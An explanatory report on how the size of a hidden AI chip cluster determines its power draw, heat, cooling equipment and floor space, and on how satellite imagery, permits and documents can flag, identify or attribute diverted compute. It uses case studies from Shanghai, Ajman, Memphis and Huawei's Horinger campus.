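# Cluster size and the physical detectability of diverted AI compute

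## What diverted compute is and what it means to detect it

Diverted compute means AI chips whose location, holder or use is forbidden by the applicable rules or has not been reported to the people who enforce them. Examples include chips that a smuggler carries past an export ban, chips that a government leaves off a list it has promised to make complete, and chips that an owner installs legally but then uses for something the permit forbids. The chance that anyone would find such chips depends mostly on how many of them are in one place.

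In September 2024, a single data center, Colossus 1, reached the computing capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, making it the largest AI site in the world at the time, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A site of that size draws roughly 100 megawatts (MW), about an eighth of the city of San Diego's average use, and its owner would struggle to hide it. A single server with eight H100s draws about as much power as three or four electric ovens and can run in a locked room behind an office, where nobody could find it by looking at buildings.

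The detection threshold lies somewhere between them, at the cluster size above which a stated search would probably find the site. The threshold depends on the search, so it differs for a satellite survey, a utility's billing records and a disgruntled employee. The range also keeps widening, because the largest sites are growing while a single server is as easy to overlook as it was in 2024. The record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, and in November 2026 the computers at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle could draw about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

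### Chips, servers and the units for counting them

An AI chip is a processor built to do very many simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Manufacturers generally sell these chips eight to a server, which is one computer in one case. A cluster is a group of servers networked to work on a single task, usually at one site.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip's H100e is its peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format, divided by the same figure for the H100.

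H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

By that measure, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100e. It puts the roughly 600,000 Ascend 910C chips that Huawei produced in 2025 at about 460,000 H100e, or a little over three-quarters of an H100e each. Newer Nvidia chips count for more than one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts one batch of about 80,000 allegedly diverted chips, half of them B200s, into about 141,000 H100e, which implies roughly 2.5 H100e per B200. A report of "5,000 chips" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the model. H100e measures peak arithmetic speed but not memory or the links between chips, so two clusters with the same H100e can perform quite differently on the same job.

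A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a job is measured in total FLOP, and computing speed in FLOP/s. An H100 manages at most about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a common format for training, so 1,000 of them running at that speed for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) would perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Real jobs reach only part of the peak. One hundred H100s would reach the same total in 300 days, if the job split up equally well. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that an agreement can limit either total FLOP or FLOP/s, and that the two limits catch different people. A limit on speed is in effect a limit on cluster size, which has physical signs. An owner willing to wait can exceed a limit on total FLOP with a cluster small enough to have hardly any physical signs.

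Diverted compute can do three kinds of work. Training builds a model from scratch by adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit a very large body of data. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further, typically to add a skill or remove a restriction, and usually needs far less compute. Inference is running the model to get answers.

### Who diverts compute, and who looks for it

Detecting diverted compute can mean two quite different searches, and only one of them is under way. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers have met the Chinese demand for these chips, and customs officers, prosecutors and journalists have been tracking them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a 90% range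 from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The known cases range from a student with six chips to that batch of 80,000, and most of the allegations behind the larger totals have yet to be proven in court.

Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI notes, so a buyer of smuggled chips there mainly needs to hide the purchase from the manufacturer and American investigators. What counts as diverted also depends on the rules in force at the time. As of April 2026, Chinese companies could, with some exceptions, legally rent the same chips in foreign data centers. By December, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, the US Commerce Department had said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licenses, with an exception for US-headquartered firms.

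The other search would begin if states agreed to limit AI development and wanted to check on each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as an answer to how Washington and Beijing would each verify that the other was keeping to a bilateral deal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that job into checking that declared computing is what its owner claims and checking that no undeclared computing exists. Finding diverted compute is part of the second task. Here the party hiding compute may be a government, which, unlike a smuggler, can build on a military base, supply its own electricity and close its airspace.

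No such agreement is in force. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November their leaders agreed that humans should stay in control of major military decisions involving AI, but did not explain how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither step limits chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, describes verification methods of varying maturity that still need more research and testing.

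The practical evidence on detection consists of prosecutions, investigative journalism and surveys of large data centers whose owners didn't try to hide them. These record real events but overrepresent the cases that somebody caught, and Epoch AI's estimate of the share of chip diversion that comes to light ranges from 10% to 80%. Claims about clusters that a state is deliberately hiding come almost entirely from proposals based on equipment catalogs, building statistics and a few small tests. Such reasoning can be good, but Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their central figure for what satellites can find rests on one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

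### Flagging, identifying, attributing

Detecting diverted compute can mean three things, which are often confused. Flagging a site means noticing that it is unusual, for example because it has too much cooling for its size or an electricity load that never dips at night. Identifying it means establishing that it holds AI chips. Attributing it means establishing whose chips they are and that they break a rule.

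A case from Shanghai shows that detecting a data center can be very different from detecting diverted compute inside it. The Yangtze River Delta Project is a data center with ties to the founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation. Anyone can go and look at the building, and computers are expected there. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, revealed that the hardware inside included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Shipping those chips to China has always required a US license. Nvidia's chief executive once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. They are about two meters tall and often weigh more than 1,500 kg, but their size and weight don't help an observer in the street or in orbit once they are indoors.

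The rack came to light because Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged it as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the paperwork gave its serial number. Reporters ran the number through a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built it. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Gigabyte declined to name the rack's first buyer and that the route to China remains unclear. The reporters could identify the chips and the company that had pledged them, but not whoever broke the export rule, and better satellite pictures would not have helped at any point.

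Overhead images are good at flagging sites, but they can leave the owner and user of the chips unclear, even at enormous sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI acknowledges this limit in its own survey, which uses permits to fill the gaps. Identification usually requires closer evidence, such as an inspector's report, a photograph from inside or a purchase record. Attribution nearly always depends on documents and people.

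How much of this a searcher needs depends on the purpose. A prosecutor needs attribution. An inspectorate might need only a flag if an international agreement let it visit suspicious sites on demand, as several of the proposals would. But following up flags is practical only when few ordinary buildings trigger them. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings with heavy commercial cooling, and five of them conceal clusters. A screening method that catches all five and wrongly flags just 1% of the rest produces about 1,000 addresses, so inspectors would make about 200 visits for each cluster they found. The wrongly flagged sites would be look-alikes such as hospitals, cold stores, and ordinary data centers. Smaller clusters have more look-alikes, and for small sites the number of look-alikes can matter more than camera resolution.

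### Five sizes, and the order of the work

Whether a hidden cluster could be found depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten consider four sizes, each ten times the last, from 100 to 100,000 H100e. A single server is worth adding as a fifth, smaller size, because it is the smallest amount in which these chips are normally traded.

| Size (H100e) | Number of eight-chip H100 servers | Rough physical form |
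|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | One case, in a rack or a back room |
| 100 | 12 or 13 | Fits in a 12-meter container |
| 1,000 | 125 | A small data center with cooling units like a hotel's |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | A building of about 2,000 square meters with its own cooling towers |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | The largest AI site in the world in September 2024 |

The steps are wide because we can't say whether the threshold for a given search is 4,000 chips or 6,000, but we can often say that a method works at 10,000 and fails at 100. The middle column assumes H100s, and its figures would be smaller with newer chips. At roughly 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, the one rack in Shanghai comes to about 180 H100e, nearly twice the second size on the list, and is about the size of a very large fridge. The smallest size also matters to some people, since one proposed agreement would start monitoring at 16 H100s, or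 two servers.

To judge whether a diverted cluster would be found, an analyst first estimates its power draw, heat output and floor area, because most detection methods depend on those quantities and only indirectly on the number of chips. The analyst then asks of each physical sign who could observe it, from where, with whose permission, and how many innocent buildings show the same thing. Purchase records need separate treatment because they concern the chips, not the building. Scher and Thiergart expect tracing purchases to be more reliable than trying to spot secret data centers.

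The next step is to ask what a cluster could do if every search missed it. A search that can't find clusters below 1,000 H100e is good enough if no smaller cluster could do serious harm, but close to useless if 100 H100e would suffice. It makes sense to combine the separate lines of evidence only after answering this question. Combining them helps most when the methods fail for different reasons. For example, a building that looks ordinary from above may still have an unusual electricity bill. The analyst also has to allow for an owner who knows what the searchers are looking for and removes the signs one by one.

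The last step is to estimate how the answer will change over time. Koopmanschap and Barten name two trends that lower the size of cluster a search must be able to find, even if the search itself gets no worse. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Better chips, along with methods for training across slow connections, let the same compute fit into smaller or more scattered places.

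## Converting a number of chips into power, cooling and floor space

Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is often easier to see than the computers. An analyst who knows the number and model of chips can estimate the cluster's power use with a few multiplications, then use that figure to estimate the cooling and floor space it needs.

### From chips to megawatts

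The calculation starts with the power one chip draws and multiplies it by three overhead factors, each accounting for another layer of equipment.

Facility power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × network overhead × building overhead

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts in the version for eight-chip servers, according to the chip's datasheet, so eight of them draw up to 5.6 kW. Nvidia's own eight-chip server, the DGX H100, draws up to about 10.2 kW in total, according to its datasheet. Ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans use most of the other 4.6 kW. Dividing 10.2 by 5.6 gives a server overhead of 1.82.

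The network overhead covers the switches that connect the servers, plus storage and management computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a factor of 1.14 for every type of chip. An Nvidia design guide (2023) lists the peak power of every component in a cluster of 127 servers, which allows a check on this figure. The servers total 1,295 kW and the whole system 1,442 kW, a ratio of 1.11.

The building overhead, or power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the site's total power divided by the power of its computers. Cooling accounts for much of the overhead, and lighting and losses in the electrical equipment add the rest. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence otherwise. These are peak figures, for a hot day with every chip busy. Yearly averages are lower, and Google's was 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. The owner of a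 diverted cluster in a converted warehouse is unlikely to match Google's engineering, so 1.4 is the safer assumption.

One H100 needs a supply of 0.7 kW × 1.82 × 1.14 × 1.4, or about 2.0 kW. A thousand therefore need about 2 MW, of which only about a third reaches the chips.

The same steps work for newer hardware. In 2026 Nvidia is shipping the DGX B300, an eight-chip server from its Blackwell generation, which it rates at 14.5 kW. With the same overheads, each B300 chip needs about 2.9 kW of facility power, nearly 50% more than an H100, but it is also faster. Nvidia gives the server's peak 8-bit speed as 72 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Peak speeds like this usually assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. Training rarely uses sparsity, so Epoch AI halves these speeds before converting to H100e. After halving, one B300 server equals about 18 H100e.

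| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Power of an eight-chip server | 10.2 kW | 14.5 kW |
| H100e per server | 8 | 18.2 |
| Server power per H100e | 1.28 kW | 0.80 kW |
| With networking and storage (× 1.14) | 1.45 kW | 0.91 kW |
| With cooling and losses (× 1.4) | 2.03 kW | 1.27 kW |

The fourth row is what Epoch AI calls IT power, and the last is facility power.

### Why the published ratios differ

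Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW per H100e. Scher and Thiergart estimate 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW each. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* page lists an estimated 151,000 H100e on 133 MW of IT power at a site in Utah, or 0.88 kW each. The figures differ mostly because they count different things.

Scher and Thiergart multiply the power of Nvidia's server by the number of servers, which gives 127.5 MW for 100,000 chips before rounding and leaves out networking and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the same server and round down, which is reasonable when the sizes they compare differ by factors of ten. Epoch AI's figure includes networking but not cooling. It is lower because Epoch AI thinks the chips at Eagle Mountain are B300s, and it nearly matches the 0.91 kW in the table.

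That match is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI usually estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, infers the type of chip from what the owner has been buying, and calculates the computing capacity from those two. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* page lists 536,000 H100e and 471 MW for a much larger site in Ohio, which is again 0.88 kW per H100e. Identical ratios at two such different sites suggest that the figure comes from Epoch AI's model, not from measurements at either site. The ratio changes with other chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page implies about 1.2 kW per H100e for a site that runs several generations of Google's own chips.

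None of the three rules includes cooling, so each understates what the site draws from the grid. An H100 site draws about 1.7 kW per chip in total for an efficient owner and 2.0 kW for an ordinary one. Epoch AI's *Estimation* has an older formula that gives only 1.45 kW, because it has no separate factor for networking between servers and uses a building overhead of 1.14, the average for AI sites. Any of these estimates is uncertain by about 40%.

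A site with 100,000 H100s would therefore have a peak capacity of 175 to 200 MW, which is well above the round figure of 100 MW. Data centers typically average 60–80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so 100 MW is closer to the average use at an efficient site.

The correction matters when a search can only find sites above a certain power. Suppose a method finds most sites above 10 MW of facility power. Under the 1 kW rule, it would find most clusters above 10,000 H100e. With the overheads included, that threshold falls to about 5,000 H100s, or about 8,000 H100e if the chips are B300s.

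### Why the electricity comes out as heat

A processor turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, whereas an aluminum smelter stores part of its energy in the metal. As the processor moves electric charge on and off billions of tiny switches, resistance in the circuits produces the heat. The results of the calculation and the signals that leave the building carry almost no energy. The energy that fans give to the air also becomes heat as friction slows the air down.

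Nvidia's specifications reflect this. The 2023 design guide gives the heat output of a DGX H100 as 34,804 British thermal units per hour, which is 10.2 kW, exactly the server's electrical rating. (The server's user guide, also from Nvidia, has a higher figure of 38,557, equivalent to 11.3 kW. That exceeds the maximum power in the same document, so the lower number is the one to use.)

The design guide specifies at least 4.4 cubic meters of air per minute for every kilowatt. A single H100 server needs about 45 cubic meters a minute, the volume of a small office, and warms that air by about 11°C. In a closed office of that size with no cooling, the air would warm by roughly 11°C every minute until the walls and furniture began to absorb some of the heat. It would exceed Nvidia's 30°C limit for the server's intake air within minutes.

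Cooling equipment moves heat outdoors and adds some of its own, so the heat leaving a site very nearly equals its electricity supply. An owner therefore can't make the site less visible by leaving out the cooling. The owner can choose where the heat goes, but can reduce the amount only by running fewer or more efficient chips.

### The five sizes in physical terms

The lower end of each range in the table below assumes B300 servers and the upper end assumes H100 servers, both with a building overhead of 1.4. The smallest size assumes one H100 server with no extra networking.

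| Size (H100e) | Heat from the computers | Facility power | Usual cooling equipment | Floor space | Rough cost | Familiar load of about the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kW | 14 kW | One air conditioner, as for a house | 2 m² | $0.3 million | 14 US homes |
| 100 | 90–145 kW | 130–200 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 30 m², a 12-meter container | $3.5–5.5 million | A mid-size business with a lot of refrigeration |
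| 1,000 | 0.9–1.5 MW | 1.3–2 MW | A few air-cooled chillers | 200 m² | $35–55 million | A large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse |
| 10,000 | 9–15 MW | 13–20 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 2,000 m² | $350–550 million | A paper mill or a large university campus |
| 100,000 | 90–145 MW | 130–200 MW | Rows of towers, chillers or dry coolers | 20,000 m² | $3.5–5.5 billion | A city of 100,000 people |

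The comparison with homes uses the figure of about a million US homes per GW from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The loads in the middle rows are Koopmanschap and Barten's examples of customers with similarly steady demand. The city comparison comes from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data center industry.

The costs follow Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. The figure for a single server covers hardware only. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024), a paper on the design of very large AI data centers, gives a similar hardware cost of $23 per watt, based on a price of $3 million for a 72-chip Blackwell rack drawing 130 kW. The construction cost is less certain for a diverted cluster, because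 an owner who reuses an existing building avoids much of it. A smuggler may also charge far more than the list price for the chips.

### Where the cooling equipment changes

One H100 server needs three tons of refrigeration (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat), about what a central air conditioner provides for an American house. Installing the server also takes some electrical work. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) describes one such server in a standard rack on a three-phase, 208-volt supply, cooled by a heat exchanger in the rack's rear door that was fed with chilled water at 15.5°C. Nvidia warns that the server's noise exceeds 98 decibels at one meter and makes the operator responsible for hearing protection. Neighbors might complain about the noise, but people outside would not learn much from the equipment.

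A cluster of 100 H100e needs about 30 to 40 tons of cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten give the example of Vertiv's ready-made container data center, which comes with two to six cooling units that release their heat through outdoor condensers. These condensers look like the air-conditioning units on ordinary shops and offices. Packaged air conditioning of this kind serves 43% of US commercial buildings.

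Around 1 MW, designers usually switch to air-cooled chillers, which cool water and pump it to the computers. A chiller is a long box with fans on top that stands on the roof or on a concrete pad and provides a few hundred tons of cooling. Three hundred tons is about 1 MW, so a cluster of 1,000 H100e needs one or two chillers and probably a spare. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same machines. Only 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings contain 19% of commercial floor space.

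The next change comes at 5 to 10 MW, where cooling towers become economical. In a tower, warm water runs down through a stream of air, and the part that evaporates carries the heat away. In the US survey that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A cluster of 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 m², so it is the first in the table that would look odd from outside, with cooling normally found on a much larger building.

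The boundary is not sharp. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's plans for clusters of Nvidia's newest chips, include cooling towers as small as 1 MW, while a very large site may have no towers. Meta's Eagle Mountain uses dry coolers, which are banks of radiators and fans, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, uses rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans apiece. Evaporative cooling also needs little equipment. Epoch AI counts seven towers beside one Google building in Omaha and estimates that together they can remove about 210 MW of heat. One tower of that size could serve roughly 20,000 H100s. A site's power use determines how much heat it must remove, but the number of cooling machines visible in an aerial image depends on the cooling method.

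### Floor space, dense racks and liquid cooling

Floor space is a much less reliable guide to the size of a cluster than power. An H100 server weighs 130 kg and is about as big as a large suitcase. Nvidia recommends four per rack, which comes to 40.8 kW in a cabinet 80 cm wide. If a room can't cool 40 kW per rack, the owner can put one server in each rack and use four times as many racks. A group of 32 servers uses 326 kW in either layout. Nvidia's guide describes this as using floor space to make up for weak cooling.

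At the recommended density, 1,000 H100s need 32 racks, plus about eight more for networking and storage. With aisles as wide as Nvidia recommends, they fill about 70 m², the size of a small apartment. The racks for 10,000 H100s would take about 700 m² of the 2,000 m² in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. The rest is available for electrical equipment, pumps, corridors and loading, so doubling rack density would not halve the building's floor space. The table's figures for 1,000 and 100,000 H100e simply scale that estimate. The largest falls within the 10,000 to 100,000 m² that Pilz and Heim give for big data centers.

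Air cooling limits how densely chips can be packed. Supermicro puts the cooling needed for a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, at 227 kW. Removing that heat with air would require blowing about 1,000 cubic meters a minute through a single cabinet. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so five to six liters a second would be enough with a 10°C rise in temperature. Designers therefore run coolant through metal plates on the chips. Vera Rubin is the first Nvidia system to rely entirely on liquid cooling, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge*.

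Liquid cooling reduces the power overhead, but all the heat must still leave the building. Nvidia lists an inlet temperature of 45°C for the Vera Rubin rack. Outdoor air is almost always cooler than that, so radiators and fans can often remove the heat without a chiller's compressors. At a building overhead of 1.4, however, even a cooling system that used no electricity would cut the site's total power by less than 30%. The dry coolers that replace the chillers outside are also large and need fans.

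Newer chips can greatly reduce the floor space needed for a given amount of compute. By Nvidia's figures, one Rubin chip equals almost nine H100e, so a single rack holds about 640 H100e. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, describes an eight-chip Rubin server that draws about 24 kW and fits in a case roughly 9 cm tall. It has the capacity of nearly nine H100 servers but needs plumbing to run.

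Supermicro's basic unit for these systems has 1,152 chips in 16 racks, or about 10,000 H100e. The racks and their aisles would fit in a room of about 30 m², no larger than a shipping container. The unit needs a 5 MW supply, less than a third of what H100s would need for the same capacity, because its chips do more computation per watt. But removing 5 MW of heat would still require, outside the room, a cooling plant the size of a hospital's.

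## Finding a cluster from above: construction, cooling equipment and heat

Cooling equipment has to release its heat outdoors, so satellite photographs of a building's roof and grounds can give a rough idea of how much computing goes on inside. Epoch AI uses such photographs to map large AI data centers, and it publishes its procedure in enough detail for others to judge it. The procedure works well on sites that have already been noticed, but finding a site that nobody has mentioned is much harder, and there is little public evidence that it can be done with satellite images.

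### From a tip to an estimate in megawatts

The search usually starts with a tip. Epoch AI's researchers collect candidates from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media. For example, they learned of new Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus complex in an Ohio business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

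Cooling units, backup generators and a substation, if they appear together, distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The cooling units are boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the walls. The generators, usually diesel, are plainer boxes in a row along the building. In the United States the substation looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside its own building, with only the cables showing.

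The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with pixels 10 meters wide, which is enough to date when land was cleared and when a roof went up. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less. A large cooling tower fan is 5.5 meters across, which is about 18 pixels at 30 cm but only about half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image.

The researchers then turn the count into power:

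IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The model estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the area it covers, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same units have to remove. For the Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model gives 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

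Few estimates are likely to be that close. The heat a cooling unit removes depends heavily on how its owner runs it, including the fan speed, which a photograph doesn't show. Based on product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the researchers had adjusted the model using those same cases, so the comparison overstates its accuracy. Epoch AI's additional analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so an estimate of 100 MW would usually mean a true value between about 70 and 140 MW.

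Misidentifying the type of cooling unit can throw off an estimate more than a wrong guess about fan speed. When the researchers applied their cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

Analysts can catch some of these errors by checking documents. A US data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and size. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although at the largest AI sites it is increasingly likely to fall well short. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for each building at OpenAI's Abilene site, based on company reports, chip counts and cooling equipment. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Many governments publish no such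 permits, and an owner who is breaking a rule has good reason to avoid applying for them, so an analyst looking for diverted compute would often have only the images.

A cluster above 10,000 H100e can lack visible cooling units, the most useful sign from above, even when nobody is trying to hide it. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Twenty thousand Trainium2 chips would amount to about 13,000 H100e. Epoch AI recognizes these buildings by their resemblance to other Amazon buildings, which would not help with a one-off design. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less viable as racks draw more power.

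### How much of the world's compute is on the map

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. The map contains 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered. Epoch AI's announcement that month put about 2.5 million H100e at 13 large US sites, out of roughly 15 million delivered. (The rounded numbers give 17%.) 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the 15% correctly, but a hurried reader could take it from the headline to be the hidden share. The share covered has since tripled, largely because the number of mapped sites has grown from 13 to 96.

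Neither percentage is a detection rate. To measure one, a researcher would need to compile a list of sites some other way and count how many the search had found. Most of the compute missing from the map is probably not hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and with some exceptions leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW could be missing. A cluster of 10,000 H100e needs 13 to 20 MW, which is well below that threshold.

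### Ajman and Memphis

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by a trained image analyst, compares two data center owners' announcements with satellite images.

The first site is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The company Khazna announced it in October 2024, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, and promised that it would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. A Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement shows the outline of the plot and disturbed ground, which confirms the company's claim that work had started. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows that parts of the site still lacked foundations, and the steel appears to have been nearing completion only in August, though the analyst allows that Khazna may have meant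 something else by "steel structures". By then the company had moved the end of its first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

Satellites suit this sort of checking because construction changes large areas of ground over many months. But an image of the same plot from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows only some storage units and two fenced yards. The analyst knew what the site would become because Khazna had since announced the project.

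The second site is Colossus 1 in Memphis, which xAI built. The analyst identified three substations there. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW, and the third was about as big as the larger one, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility's later announcements supported that figure. Estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, at 200 to 500 MW for a site with an expected capacity of 300 MW.

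The images from Memphis also showed that xAI had broken the rules. It had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Photographs could settle the matter because the permit limited the number of turbines, which are large and stand outdoors. Export controls and compute limits apply to chips, which can't be counted in photographs taken from outside the building.

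The Federation of American Scientists sees one brief chance to look inside the building, before the roof goes on, when an image of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. There is no such chance if the owner moves servers into an existing building.

### What the images settled at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses high-resolution images to estimate how much of the campus holds AI chips and how much of that is running. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Roofs in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, while those in the south and west zones have many. AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power per rack as the industry average, so Cottier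 and Bye concluded that the north zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They estimated that the four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones have a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW.

This partly answers Scher and Thiergart's 2025 doubt that satellites could tell AI data centers from others. Dense cooling can distinguish an AI data center from another data center of the same design beside it, but it could also indicate other power-hungry computing, such as bitcoin mining.

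Smaller clues can show whether a finished building is in use. A satellite camera records the colors of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves colored ghosts where its blades have moved between exposures. Water vapor above a cooling tower is another sign, though it is easier to see in cold weather. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page applies these tests image by image. In March 2026, Building 4's cooling towers were in place, but there was no vapor above them and a crane still stood over the building, so the researchers judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. In May they saw cars parked in front and colored ghosts on some of the fans, and counted the building as operational.

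The Federation of American Scientists' analyst warns that vehicles show only that staff are probably on site, and that a turning fan shows the cooling is on but not how hard the computers are working. The images were also inconclusive for Building 2, which looked structurally complete in June. Epoch AI took the date of a completion filing from a local government announcement, added three months for installing servers, and estimated that the building would be ready in late December 2026.

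The estimate of computing capacity depends even more on information from outside the images. Cottier and Bye first multiplied the cooling-based power by the reported share of racks in use in the area, about 76%, which lowers it from 286 MW to about 216 MW. The three buildings already running account for 170 MW of that. To estimate which chips were installed, they used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales of its Ascend chips over time and assumed that chips went into service about four months after sale. The result is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

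If the same buildings held Nvidia B300s instead of Huawei chips, 170 MW would support about 190,000 H100e at Epoch AI's usual 0.88 kW of IT power per H100e. That is more than twice as much compute, and the fans on the roof would look the same. Huawei has obvious reasons to use its own chips, but an investigator checking a Chinese data center for smuggled American hardware needs to know which chips are inside, and the images don't show that.

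### Heat from orbit

A thermal camera measures surface temperature, so it can show whether equipment is running. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 meters wide. The image shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active.

SatVu described the site as belonging to a bitcoin mining company. According to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, Riot Platforms' mine in Rockdale uses about 700 MW. The most prominent thermal picture of a "data center" therefore probably shows bitcoin machines, and a heat map alone wouldn't distinguish them from AI servers.

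The heat sources at Rockdale are enormous, but 1,000 H100s need only about 2 MW, all of which leaves the site as heat. At noon, 2,000 m² of parking lot can receive as much power from the sun, which delivers up to about 1 kW per square meter. Night images avoid this problem, and DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu's cameras can take them. Even so, a 1 MW air-cooled chiller is roughly 10 meters long and 2 meters wide, about the area of two pixels in SatVu's images. According to Space.com, other temperature-measuring instruments in orbit have about ten times coarser resolution, and in their images the chiller would blend into its surroundings.

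The cooling system also affects what a thermal camera records. An evaporative tower releases most of its heat in water vapor, and its surfaces stay close to air temperature. Dry coolers run warmer but spread the heat over a larger area. Exhaust air is nearly transparent to the camera, which mostly registers the surfaces the air has warmed. Two sites that release the same amount of heat can therefore look quite different, so a thermal image is better for comparing parts of one site than for estimating megawatts.

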